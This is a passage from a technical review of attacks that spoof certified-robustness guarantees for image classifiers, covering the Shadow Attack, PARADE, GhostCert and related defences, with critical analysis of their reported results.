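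The third condition also requires far more than a majority of the votes. At σ = 0.5, the classifier must assign the wrong class to 84% of the noisy copies for a radius of 0.5, and to 98% for a radius of 1.0.

### Why fooling one point is not enough

An attack on the base classifier f usually stops just past the boundary between two classes. Most noisy copies of the altered image then land on the correct side, so the majority vote returns the correct label. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured this effect on Cao and Gong's region-based classification, a majority-vote method that preceded randomized smoothing and had no certificate.

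They also built an attack, OptMargin, that makes the network misclassify 20 shifted copies of the image at once. One copy has no shift, and the other 19 have shifts of equal length in random, mutually perpendicular directions. For each copy, the loss is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class, or zero if it doesn't. The attack minimises the squared distortion plus a multiple of the summed losses. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks on 100 images from each dataset, with and without a vote over 100 random copies.

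| Images | MNIST, no vote | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Attack on a single point | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

An attack that fooled 20 copies was enough to defeat a vote of 100. The attack needed about 37% more distortion than the single-point attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly more than twice as much on MNIST, where the changes were visible but the original digit was still clear.

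OptMargin images still differed from ordinary ones at greater distances. He and colleagues measured the distance from each image to a change of class in about a thousand directions, then trained a second network on those distances and the neighbouring classes. This network distinguished the two kinds of image with at least 90.4% accuracy. The measurements took up to 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image.

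### Averaging the loss over noisy copies

To spoof a certificate, the attacker has to control f's output across the whole distribution of noisy copies. The Shadow Attack therefore draws 400 noisy copies, computes the loss on each and adjusts the image to improve the average.

An average of this kind had already failed in an ordinary attack on smoothing. Cohen and colleagues searched for a small change that would raise the average loss for the correct label, using 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. They noted that this was not the quantity an attacker cares about. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the average score. This made the attack much stronger, and they used it to train their classifiers.

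The loss for a label is −log of the score that f gives it. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and f gives the correct label a score of 0.01 on one, which it already misclassifies, and 0.9 on the other. The attacker can lower the first score to 0.0001, which changes no vote, or lower the second to 0.4, which may well change that copy's vote.

| Scores for the correct label | Average of the losses | Loss of the average score |
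|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.9 (start) | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.0001 and 0.9 | 4.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 and 0.4 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

Maximizing the average loss for the correct label can favour a useless change, one that raises the loss on noisy copies that are already misclassified. The Shadow Attack avoids this problem by minimizing the loss for a chosen wrong label instead. The copies not yet classified as that label then have the largest losses, so the search concentrates on them. This is useful to an attacker who needs a nearly unanimous vote for the wrong label.

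### The objective and its three penalties

A standard attack maximises a loss while keeping the norm of the change δ below a fixed limit. The Shadow Attack drops the limit and subtracts three penalties, each with its own weight λ:

maximise L(x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ).

Here L is large when the noisy copies of x + δ agree on the chosen wrong label.

**Total variation** (TV) is the sum of the squared differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels. Keeping it small makes the change smooth, so that it looks like shading or uneven light. The gradient from the previous section rises by ten brightness steps across the photograph and has an ℓ2 norm of 8.8. Its changes to neighbouring pixels differ by less than a twentieth of a step, whereas those of random noise with the same norm typically differ by about eight steps.

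**The colour-change penalty**, C, squares the average absolute change in each of the red, green and blue channels and adds the results. Total variation alone would not penalise an attacker for turning the whole photograph bright red, because adding the same amount to every pixel creates no differences between neighbouring pixels in the perturbation.

**Dissimilarity** (Dissim) measures how much the changes to the three channels differ at each pixel. If all three rise or fall together, the pixel becomes lighter or darker but its colour balance stays about the same.

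Ghiasi and colleagues tested two versions. The one-channel version computes a single grey pattern and adds it to all three channels, so the dissimilarity is exactly zero. The three-channel version lets the channels differ and uses the penalty to keep them close. Adjusting three times as many values gives the attacker more freedom but can tint the image.

Any wrong label will do for the attacker, so the full attack tries every wrong class and keeps the best result. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Ghiasi and colleagues considered 999 searches too much computation and tried only ten ImageNet classes, numbers 100, 200 and so on up to 1000.

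The search also requires the network's gradients. Attackers who see only the returned labels face a harder task. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, ran three label-only attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The average distortions were at least 30 times the certified radii, even though these attacks needed only to produce a wrong label, without a certificate.

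### Spoofed and natural radii

On validation images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the three-channel version of the attack always found an adversarial example, and the one-channel version found one 98.5% of the time. Ghiasi and colleagues do not break these rates down by dataset, but their published comparison of the two versions uses 100 random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. The one-channel version obtained radii almost as large as the three-channel version in that comparison.

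They write that their perturbed images received larger certified radii on average than natural images did, across models and noise levels. Their table supports this for CIFAR-10 but not for most of the ImageNet tests.

| Dataset | σ | Mean spoofed radius | Mean natural radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.22 (0.005) | 0.14 (0.056) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.111) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.234) |
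| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.85 (0.442) | 0.78 (0.556) |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.31 (0.109) | 0.30 (0.109) |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.38 (0.191) | 0.61 (0.217) |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.64 (0.322) | 1.04 (0.519) |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.65 corresponds to about 90% of the votes going to the wrong class, compared with 83% going to the predicted class at the mean radius of 0.47 for natural images. The spoofed radii also vary less. A user who put more trust in larger radii would trust the attacker's images more than genuine ones.

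The ImageNet result at σ = 0.25 is a tie, because a difference of 0.01 is well within chance with the 50 images that Vo and colleagues report using. At the two higher noise levels, the spoofed radii average only about 62% of the natural ones, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The ten-class shortcut may explain part of the shortfall. A photograph of a dog is probably closest to other breeds of dog, and the ten classes may include none of them. The table covers only this limited search, so the full attack might do better.

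Even where the spoofed radii are smaller, the radius is a poor test for attacks. If both sets of ImageNet radii at σ = 0.5 follow normal distributions with the means and standard deviations in the table, rejecting every image with a radius below 0.5 would catch about 74% of the spoofed images but also reject about 31% of the natural ones. An attacker could also keep searching until an image passed.

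The evidence for the first condition, that the image looks unchanged, is weaker. Ghiasi and colleagues show sample images, including a black swan that the smoothed classifier labels as a hook, but they report neither a test with viewers nor the ℓ2 size of their changes. In two examples that Vo and colleagues later made with the same attack, the distortion was about 13, at least seven times the minimum under the distance rule.

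### Spoofing after adversarial training

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Salman and colleagues' method, which enlarges the radii of natural images and so might make spoofed ones easier to recognise. They used σ = 0.5 and 40% of the images from their main test. The mean natural radius was 0.60, up from 0.47 for plain noise training. The mean spoofed radius was 0.65 with both training methods.

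The training therefore removed most of the gap by which spoofed radii exceeded natural ones, but it did not shrink the spoofed radii. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the larger natural radii may come from excessive invariance, but did not test this.

### Certificates that use no sampling

The attack also works on certificates that don't use random votes, such as those from bound propagation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a separate range for each unit of the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value at the midpoints is 0.4. Varying a can change this by up to 0.2 and varying b by up to 0.3, so the output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.9.

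The procedure repeats this through every layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, changing each pixel value by at most the chosen limit ε cannot alter the prediction. The certificate has no failure probability α, but the ranges are often wider than necessary.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have tight ranges. It combines interval bounds with a more precise method that bounds the outputs by linear functions of the input. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the paper's best network correctly classified and certified about 33% of the test images, a record at the time.

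CROWN-IBP trains a network to lower a loss that measures how far the guaranteed lead of the correct class falls short. Ghiasi and colleagues adjusted the image to lower the same loss for a wrong class, using the Shadow Attack penalties to keep the change smooth. They used only the one-channel version of the attack, on 17 CIFAR-10 networks for each of two values of ε.

The table below shows the error rates from their table subtracted from 100%, which makes them easier to compare. The natural column is the share of unaltered images that the networks both classified correctly and certified. The attack column is the share of attacked images that received a certificate for a wrong label. Each figure is an average over the networks in that group.

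| ε | Networks | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

On average, the attacker's images received certificates for wrong labels more often than unaltered images received them for correct labels. For ε = 2/255, the paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, much lower than the table does. The table is probably more reliable, since it gives separate figures for each group of networks. The text and the table agree at ε = 8/255.

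Here too, the attack had to fool the classifier at more than a single point. When Ghiasi and colleagues replaced the bound-based loss with an ordinary classification loss, the attack's error rates rose by about half, because many images were then misclassified but not certified.

These results rule out sampling as the cause of spoofing, so taking more votes or choosing a smaller α would not prevent it.

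### What the attack leaves intact

Ghiasi and colleagues state that their attack does not invalidate any certificate. They consider it a mistake to rely on a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. They conclude that certificates are mathematically rigorous but "not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy".

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use certificates to narrow the search. If a source image has a certified radius of 0.6, for instance, the attacker knows that every smaller change will fail and can start beyond that radius.

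### Measuring an attack by its certified radius

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses certification as a tool for attackers. It defines the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier as the radius that CERTIFY returns around the altered image, the same number defenders use to measure safety. Under this definition, a strong attack's wrong label survives further changes to the image, whether from random noise or from a defender trying to undo the attack.

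Their method, PARADE, looks for a whole region of images that f provably gives the same wrong label.

1. Run an ordinary attack many times from one source image and fit a box around the successful results.
2. Use bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the lead of the wrong class throughout the box.
3. If the limit is positive, stop. Every image in the box is adversarial.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box where this raises the limit most cheaply, keeping the total width of its sides as large as possible, and return to step 2.

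On the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, the typical box contained about 10⁵⁷³ distinct images and took about two minutes to find.

Dimitrov and colleagues then tested whether the middle of such a box is a stronger attack on the smoothed classifier. They moved the midpoint back within a set ℓ2 distance of the source image where necessary, ran CERTIFY on it, and did the same for the individual attacks. On five networks, three for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, PARADE's radii averaged two to six times those of the individual attacks. When an image is deep inside a wrongly labelled region, more of its noisy copies fall in that region than when it is near the edge.

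These spoofed certificates still had small radii. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded any source image that needed a distortion limit more than 33% above its certified radius, so by the distance rule, the certified radius around the altered image could be at most a third of the source's. The Shadow Attack obtains much larger radii because it does not limit the distortion.

PARADE depends on bound propagation through an unsmoothed network, which Dimitrov and colleagues say does not yet scale to ImageNet. Their largest network had about 62,000 neurons. Sampling would take less computation than proof, but it can miss parts of a region where few images fool the network. In a related test with rotated, scaled and sheared digits, they built 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5% of the sampled images fooled the network. In the corner of each region closest to the source image, the rate was below 50%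 for 14 regions and zero for nine.

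## Testing with perturbations confined to image regions

The Shadow Attack obtains large spoofed radii, but its distortion was about 13 in the two examples that give a figure. PARADE keeps the distortion small but obtains small radii. Vo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could obtain a large radius for a wrong label with a change that nobody would notice. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of a photograph that most affect the classifier's prediction. They call the results ghost certificates, meaning spoofed certificates on images that look unaltered. The spoofed radius is often as large as the source image's own. Vo and colleagues released the paper in November 2025, and the artificial intelligence conference AAAI published it in March 2026.

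### Choosing the image regions

GhostCert assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its parameters and the noise level σ. This attacker can compute gradients and can privately run the certification procedure to see what radius an altered image would get.

The attack begins by building a mask, which marks the pixels it may change.

1. Compute a saliency map S, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. For convolutional networks this comes from GradCAM, a standard tool based on gradients, and for transformers from the network's attention maps.
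2. Divide the photograph into natural regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. Keep every region larger than 300 pixels, and treat all the pixels outside these regions as one more candidate.
3. Score each region M by its overlap with the saliency map.
4. Combine the five regions with the highest scores into one mask, m.

With M equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and all sums running over the pixels, the overlap score is

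score(M) = Σ M·S / (Σ M + Σ S).

The numerator is the total saliency inside the region, and the denominator grows with the region's size. Suppose the saliency values in a photograph of a dog on a lawn add up to 5,000.

| Region | Pixels | Mean saliency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Body | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| One ear | 400 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Lawn | 30,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

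The head scores highest because it is similar to the salient area in position and size. The ear has the highest mean saliency but is too small to score well, and the lawn is large but has little effect on the decision.

The GradCAM saliency map alone would show where to attack, but it highlights shapeless patches that ignore the outlines of objects. Vo and colleagues found that changes confined to such patches look unnatural. A change that stops at the edge of a dog's head should be harder to see, because the photograph already has an edge there.

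### Searching within a distortion budget

GhostCert then looks for a change δ that solves

maximise Σᵢ L(f(x + ηᵢ + δ⊙m), y), subject to ‖δ⊙m‖ ≤ ε.

Here the ηᵢ are random draws of Gaussian noise, y is the correct label, L is the usual classification loss, ε is the distortion budget, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which keeps everything outside the mask unchanged. This is the untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In the targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for that label instead.

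Each step of the search moves δ a short way along the gradient, rescales it to length ε and erases the part outside the mask. Because of the rescaling, GhostCert's perturbations have a length close to ε even when a smaller change would work. The distortion sizes in its results therefore reflect the ε that the researchers chose, and smaller changes may also work.

The untargeted objective is poorly suited to an attacker who wants a certificate, because it only pushes noisy copies away from the correct label and does nothing to make them agree on a wrong one. If half of the copies of the dog photograph are classified as "wolf" and half as "fox", the attack has removed the correct label, but the procedure abstains. The targeted objective pushes all the copies towards one label, as the Shadow Attack does.

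Vo and colleagues also do not list the number of search steps, which anyone repeating the work would need to know. The step size is 0.0001, so with a budget of 4 the search would need 40,000 steps to travel a distance equal to the budget. After a few hundred steps, δ would still be close to the first gradient. Their code may differ from the printed algorithm.

### Why a mask might beat penalties

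The Shadow Attack's objective includes penalties for rough or colourful changes, so the search has to balance the attack's strength against its appearance. Vo and colleagues argue that this trade-off makes it hard to find a small change that also receives a certificate. GhostCert uses the mask to deal with appearance beforehand, then optimizes a single objective within a fixed budget. Vo and colleagues also cite earlier work by three of their team on attacks without access to gradients, which tended to concentrate their changes in salient parts of the image even though they weren't designed to.

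Restricting an attack to a mask can't lower the smallest distortion that works, however, because an attacker without the mask could make the same change. For small changes, the effect on a network's score is roughly proportional to the norm of the gradient over the pixels that the attacker may alter. A mask that contains a share q of the squared gradient norm therefore keeps about √q of the full effect, which is 71% for a random half of the pixels.

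GhostCert probably achieves lower ℓ2 distortion than the Shadow Attack because it drops the penalties, since a smooth pattern of light and shade is an inefficient way to change a network's scores. The mask may help the search, and it may help hide the change. Vo and colleagues do not report results for the same search at the same budgets without a mask, which would separate these effects.

### Defences, images and budgets

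Vo and colleagues attacked three smoothed classifiers on ImageNet.

- The single model is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images.
- The ensemble averages three ResNet-50 networks with consistency training, following Horváth and colleagues.
- DensePure places a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer.

They tested the single model and the ensemble at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and DensePure at 0.25 and 0.5. For each combination they chose 100 validation images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified. The sets covered 94 to 97 different classes on average.

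The researchers ran GhostCert with distortion budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and compared it with the original Shadow Attack and a version of the Shadow Attack held to the same budgets. In the targeted tests, each image had one target label, taken from the next image in the dataset with a different label. This choice is effectively arbitrary, so most targets probably looked nothing like the source.

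The study used 1,000 noisy copies of each image for certification, with α = 0.001, and ten more to pick the candidate class. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 for certification and 100 to pick the class. With only 1,000 copies, the certified radius of any source or altered image cannot exceed about 0.62 at σ = 0.25, 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 2.46 at σ = 1.0.

### A radius of 1.23 at distortion 4

In one of the paper's examples, the source image has a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert alters the image with a distortion of 4, and the wrong label receives a radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack gets a radius of 1.14 from the same image with a distortion of 13.28.

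Under the distance rule, the minimum distortion is the sum of the two certified radii, provided all three figures use the same scale. Cohen and colleagues count the full brightness range as 1. GhostCert adds its change and the noise to the same image, and its noise levels match those of Cohen and colleagues, so its distortion of 4 should be on this scale too.

The minimum distortion is then 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, and GhostCert used about two and a half times that. The Shadow Attack used more than eight times its own minimum of 1.54. In a second example, the source had a radius of 0.58 and GhostCert produced a spoofed radius of 1.23. It used a distortion of 6, and the minimum was 1.81.

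The spoofed radius of 1.23 is the largest that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5, so all 1,000 noisy copies must have received the same wrong label. A larger sample might have certified a larger radius. The Shadow Attack also reached the 1.23 limit in the second example, with a distortion of 12.94, so the radii cannot be used to rank the two attacks there.

The certificate in this example is true because the altered image has a certified radius of 1.23, and its source lies well outside that radius, at a distance of 4. Vo and colleagues write that the certificate still correctly rules out an adversarial example "in the chosen bounded norm".

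### Success rates and spoofed radii

Vo and colleagues present most of their results as graphs and give these figures in the text.

| Defence | Attack | GhostCert | Shadow Attack, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, σ = 0.25 | Untargeted | about 100% | at most about 40% |
| Ensemble, σ = 0.25 | Targeted | over 80% | just over 20% |
| DensePure, σ = 0.25 | Untargeted | 30–100%, depending on budget | 30–65% |

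Against the single model, GhostCert succeeded more often than either version of the Shadow Attack at all three noise levels, in both untargeted and targeted tests. The ensemble greatly weakened the Shadow Attack but made little difference to GhostCert in the untargeted tests. Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure remains the most effective of the defences. They report only untargeted attacks on it, so the study does not show whether an attacker could choose the wrong label that DensePure certifies.

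The spoofed radii depended more on the setting. For untargeted attacks on the single model, they approached or exceeded the source images' radii. Against the ensemble, they did so at σ = 0.5 but fell below the source radii for every attack at σ = 1.0. On DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. The paper's abstract describes radii "larger than the source class", which is accurate for only some of these settings.

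### Why a chosen label is harder at high noise

The same distortion budget can change vote shares much less at σ = 1.0 than at σ = 0.25. For any class, σΦ⁻¹(vote share) can rise by at most one unit per unit of distortion, so the distortion needed to raise a class from one vote share to another grows in proportion to σ. If the target class receives one vote in a million on the source image, the limits on any attack are as follows.

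| Noise level | Least distortion for half the votes | Least distortion for the largest radius that 1,000 votes allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

At σ = 0.25, even the smallest budget exceeds both limits. At σ = 1.0, a budget of 4 is too small to give such a class a majority, and a budget of 6 is too small to give it a near-unanimous vote. Untargeted attacks are easier because the best wrong label often already has a fair share of the votes.

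The calculation also gives the least possible distortion for the worked example, where the actual distortion was 4. The minimum was 2.4 if the wrong label began with 1% of the votes, and 3.6 if it began with one vote in a million. GhostCert may therefore have come closer to the minimum than the sum of the radii suggests.

### What counted as a success

In the main text, Vo and colleagues define untargeted success as misclassification. In the appendix, they count as a success every image that the procedure does not certify as the source label, a definition they attribute to *Breaking certified defenses*. This definition includes abstentions, so some of the untargeted successes may have produced no spoofed certificate.

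The difference matters because causing an abstention takes far less distortion than spoofing a certificate. With 1,000 votes and α = 0.001, the procedure abstains unless the candidate class gets about 550 votes. For the source image with a radius of 0.40, a well-aimed change only slightly larger than 0.40 could reduce the correct label's votes below that number, whereas the spoofed certificate requires a change of at least 1.63.

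Choosing the candidate from ten noisy copies adds some abstentions by chance. Suppose an altered image still gets 60% of its votes for the correct label and 40% for one rival. With ten copies and ties broken at random, the rival is chosen about 27% of the time. The procedure then tests the rival, finds that it lacks a majority and abstains. The appendix's definition would count this as a successful attack, even though the smoothed classifier still labels the image correctly.

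For the targeted attacks on the single model, Vo and colleagues' table gives the percentage of attacked images on which the procedure abstained. They do not report abstentions for the untargeted attacks.

| Budget | GhostCert, σ = 0.25 | GhostCert, σ = 0.5 | GhostCert, σ = 1.0 | Bounded Shadow, σ = 0.25 | Bounded Shadow, σ = 0.5 | Bounded Shadow, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 14% | 8% | 9% |
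| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% | 31% | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% | 21% | 38% | 39% |

The original Shadow Attack, which has no budget, caused 25%, 27% and 34% abstentions at the three noise levels.

At σ = 1.0, abstentions become more common as the budget grows, because more images lose their correct label without being given the target label. At σ = 0.25, abstentions nearly disappear at the larger budgets, where most images are given the target label. Abstentions are much more common at σ = 0.5. With a budget of 2, the procedure abstained on 84% of images at that noise level but on only 8% at each of the others. Vo and colleagues do not explain this difference.

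They treat abstention as a separate attack, a denial of service, and suggest that GhostCert generally causes more of it than the Shadow Attack when the two have similar success rates. The table supports this only at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, the abstention rates of GhostCert and the bounded Shadow Attack differ by at most six points in either direction.

If untargeted attacks led to abstentions at rates close to those for σ = 0.5, abstentions could account for much of their apparent success. The targeted results avoid this problem, because Vo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the procedure certifies the chosen label. The success rate of over 80% against the ensemble at σ = 0.25 is therefore the paper's best evidence that GhostCert reliably produces spoofed certificates.

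The average spoofed radius covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. These probably include a large share of sources with small radii, which are easier to attack. If the comparison line in the graphs is the average over all 100 source images, the graphs compare these easier cases with the full set. Comparing each altered image with its own source would show how often the spoofed radius is larger.

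### Testing the mask

Vo and colleagues tried other masks against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, using 20 images. The table gives the success rate for each mask.

| Pixels that the attack may change | Untargeted, budget 2 | Untargeted, budget 10 | Targeted, budget 2 | Targeted, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most salient regions (GhostCert) | 35% | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Random half of all pixels | 33% | 90% | 0% | 5% |
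| Five random regions | 10% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Three most salient regions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| Seven most salient regions | 30% | 90% | 0% | 35% |

For untargeted attacks, choosing regions by saliency made almost no difference compared with perturbing a random half of the pixels. With 20 images, each image accounts for five percentage points, so the 33% must come from a different number of images or an average of several runs.

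For targeted attacks with a budget of 10, GhostCert's mask raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, or from one image to six. If the two masks were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Vo and colleagues present the result as evidence for their method, but it needs a larger test to confirm it.

Five random regions did much worse than either, and with a budget of 10 the gap between 45% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. Random regions can miss the dog entirely, whereas a random half of all pixels always includes about half of the dog. The attack evidently needs access to the pixels that the network relies on, but those pixels don't have to form natural shapes. Natural outlines may still make the change harder to see, but these tests did not measure that.

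The targeted column for a budget of 2 contains only zeros, as expected from the limits above. At σ = 0.5, a distortion of 2 cannot produce a certificate for a class that starts with fewer than about five votes in 100,000. Even with a budget of 10, GhostCert reached the chosen label on only 30% of the images at σ = 0.5, compared with 80% at σ = 0.25.

### Whether people notice the change

A smaller ℓ2 distortion does not always make a change less visible. A distortion of 4 changes each value by 2.6 brightness steps when it is spread over a whole colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but by 9.3 steps when it is confined to the dog's head, which covers 4,000 pixels in the earlier example. The Shadow Attack's distortion of 13.28 comes to 8.7 steps per value over the whole image. It is also smooth, whereas GhostCert has no penalty that keeps neighbouring changes similar.

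Vo and colleagues therefore asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the more natural image in each pair. For each budget, they showed workers ten pairs of images on which both attacks had succeeded. One pair contained an obvious manipulation so that the researchers could exclude anyone who answered at random. They also excluded people who finished in under a minute. Nearly 50 valid participants remained for the budgets of 2 and 10.

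| Budget | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the GhostCert image | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

The share would be 50% if the two kinds of image looked equally natural, so people clearly preferred GhostCert's images at low distortion and modestly preferred them at high distortion. Both images in every pair were altered, so the study does not establish that GhostCert's changes are imperceptible. To test that, viewers would have to guess which photograph in a pair was altered and which was its unaltered source. The results also come from about nine useful pairs per budget, all from images on which the Shadow Attack had also succeeded.

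### Smaller changes with smaller certificates

Small changes had produced certificates for wrong labels before GhostCert. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change that makes a smoothed classifier certify a wrong label with a radius above zero. They ruled out a radius of zero, which an image exactly on the border between two classes would have, because they thought it would probably prompt an operator to inspect the image.

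Their attack uses certificates to guide the search in two stages.

1. While the label is still correct, every step is longer than the current certified radius.
2. Once the label is wrong, the attack moves the image back towards its source by slightly less than the wrong label's certified radius. The label must stay wrong, so the attack can repeat this and reduce the distortion safely.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 63% of images, with a median distortion of 1.14 among the successful attacks. An ordinary gradient attack on the smoothed classifier succeeded on 82% of images, with a median of 2.05. Cullen and colleagues' attack took about 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 51 for the gradient attack.

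Both medians are close to or below GhostCert's smallest budget, but the second stage of the attack also reduces the spoofed radius as it reduces the distortion, because each step back towards the source brings the image closer to the border between the classes. GhostCert instead uses extra distortion to move the image well past that border, so its contribution is a large spoofed radius at moderate distortion. Vo and colleagues did not include the earlier attack among their baselines, so nobody has measured how the spoofed radius grows with distortion when both methods run on the same network.

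### Defences published in 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no replication of GhostCert, reply to it or defence designed against it. Two defences from October 2026 address related attacks, but neither covers GhostCert.

In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can change the pixels in one small square of the image in any way, for example with a sticker. Their system covers different parts of the image with blank masks, at least one of which hides the whole square, and checks whether the predicted label stays the same as it adds more masks. If the checks succeed, no single further patch could change the label. Removing the attacker's patch also changes only that one square, so the unaltered image must get the same label. The guarantee assumes that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly.

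MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images attacked with square patches 16 pixels wide, where the leading earlier method failed completely. Each patch covers 256 pixels. GhostCert combines five segmented regions of more than 300 pixels each, so its changes extend well beyond the patch this guarantee allows. MRCert's guarantee also holds for changes far too strong for any ℓ2 certificate, provided they stay inside the square.

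*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect attacks and refuse to classify them. If the network's scores change at a limited rate, a perturbation within a small ℓ2 limit cannot push an image far past the border between classes. The wrong label then scores only slightly higher than the next one, so the detector refuses inputs whose top two scores are close. On CIFAR-10, the detectors refused every attack the researchers tried within the ℓ2 limit, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

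GhostCert produces the opposite kind of image, one far past the decision boundary, where the classifier gives nearly all noisy copies the same wrong label. A detector set for small changes would probably accept it. Setting the detector for larger changes makes it reject more unaltered images. With a budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the detectors rejected 3.6% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.1, which is one fortieth of the distortion in GhostCert's example. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who exceed the stated budget.

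## Adding a guarantee about the true label

To say anything about correctness, a user needs labelled images from the same source as the images to be classified.

### Counting correct certificates

The simplest method is to certify a set of labelled images and count how many of the certified predictions are right. Tables of certified accuracy usually leave out how many predictions were certified, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, released in November 2026, reports both figures for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 with about 2,000 noisy copies per image. Dividing the certified accuracy by the share of predictions that were certified gives the share of certified predictions that were correct.

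| Dataset | Radius r | Certified to r | Certified and correct | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.0% | 63.7% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61.2% | 53.0% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 44.4% | 40.7% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 30.8% | 29.6% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 83% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 87% |
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |

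For these two classifiers, predictions with a larger certified radius are correct more often, but about one in eight ImageNet predictions certified to a radius of 0.5 was wrong. The share of wrong predictions also depends on the system. With a diffusion denoiser and a large transformer as f, smoothing certified 79.0% of the ImageNet images to a radius of 0.25, and 70% of those predictions were correct. Users therefore have to measure the share on their own system.

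Counting sets no limit on how far this share can fall under attack.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled data to return a set of classes instead of a single class, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. The theorem comes from a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) applies it to smoothed classifiers. For a miss rate of β, the procedure has four steps.

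1. Choose a score that measures how well each class fits an image. This can be the network's own score for the class, or the share of noisy copies that f assigns to it.
2. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute the score of the true label on each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in place β(n + 1), rounded down.
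4. For a new image, return every class whose score is at least q.

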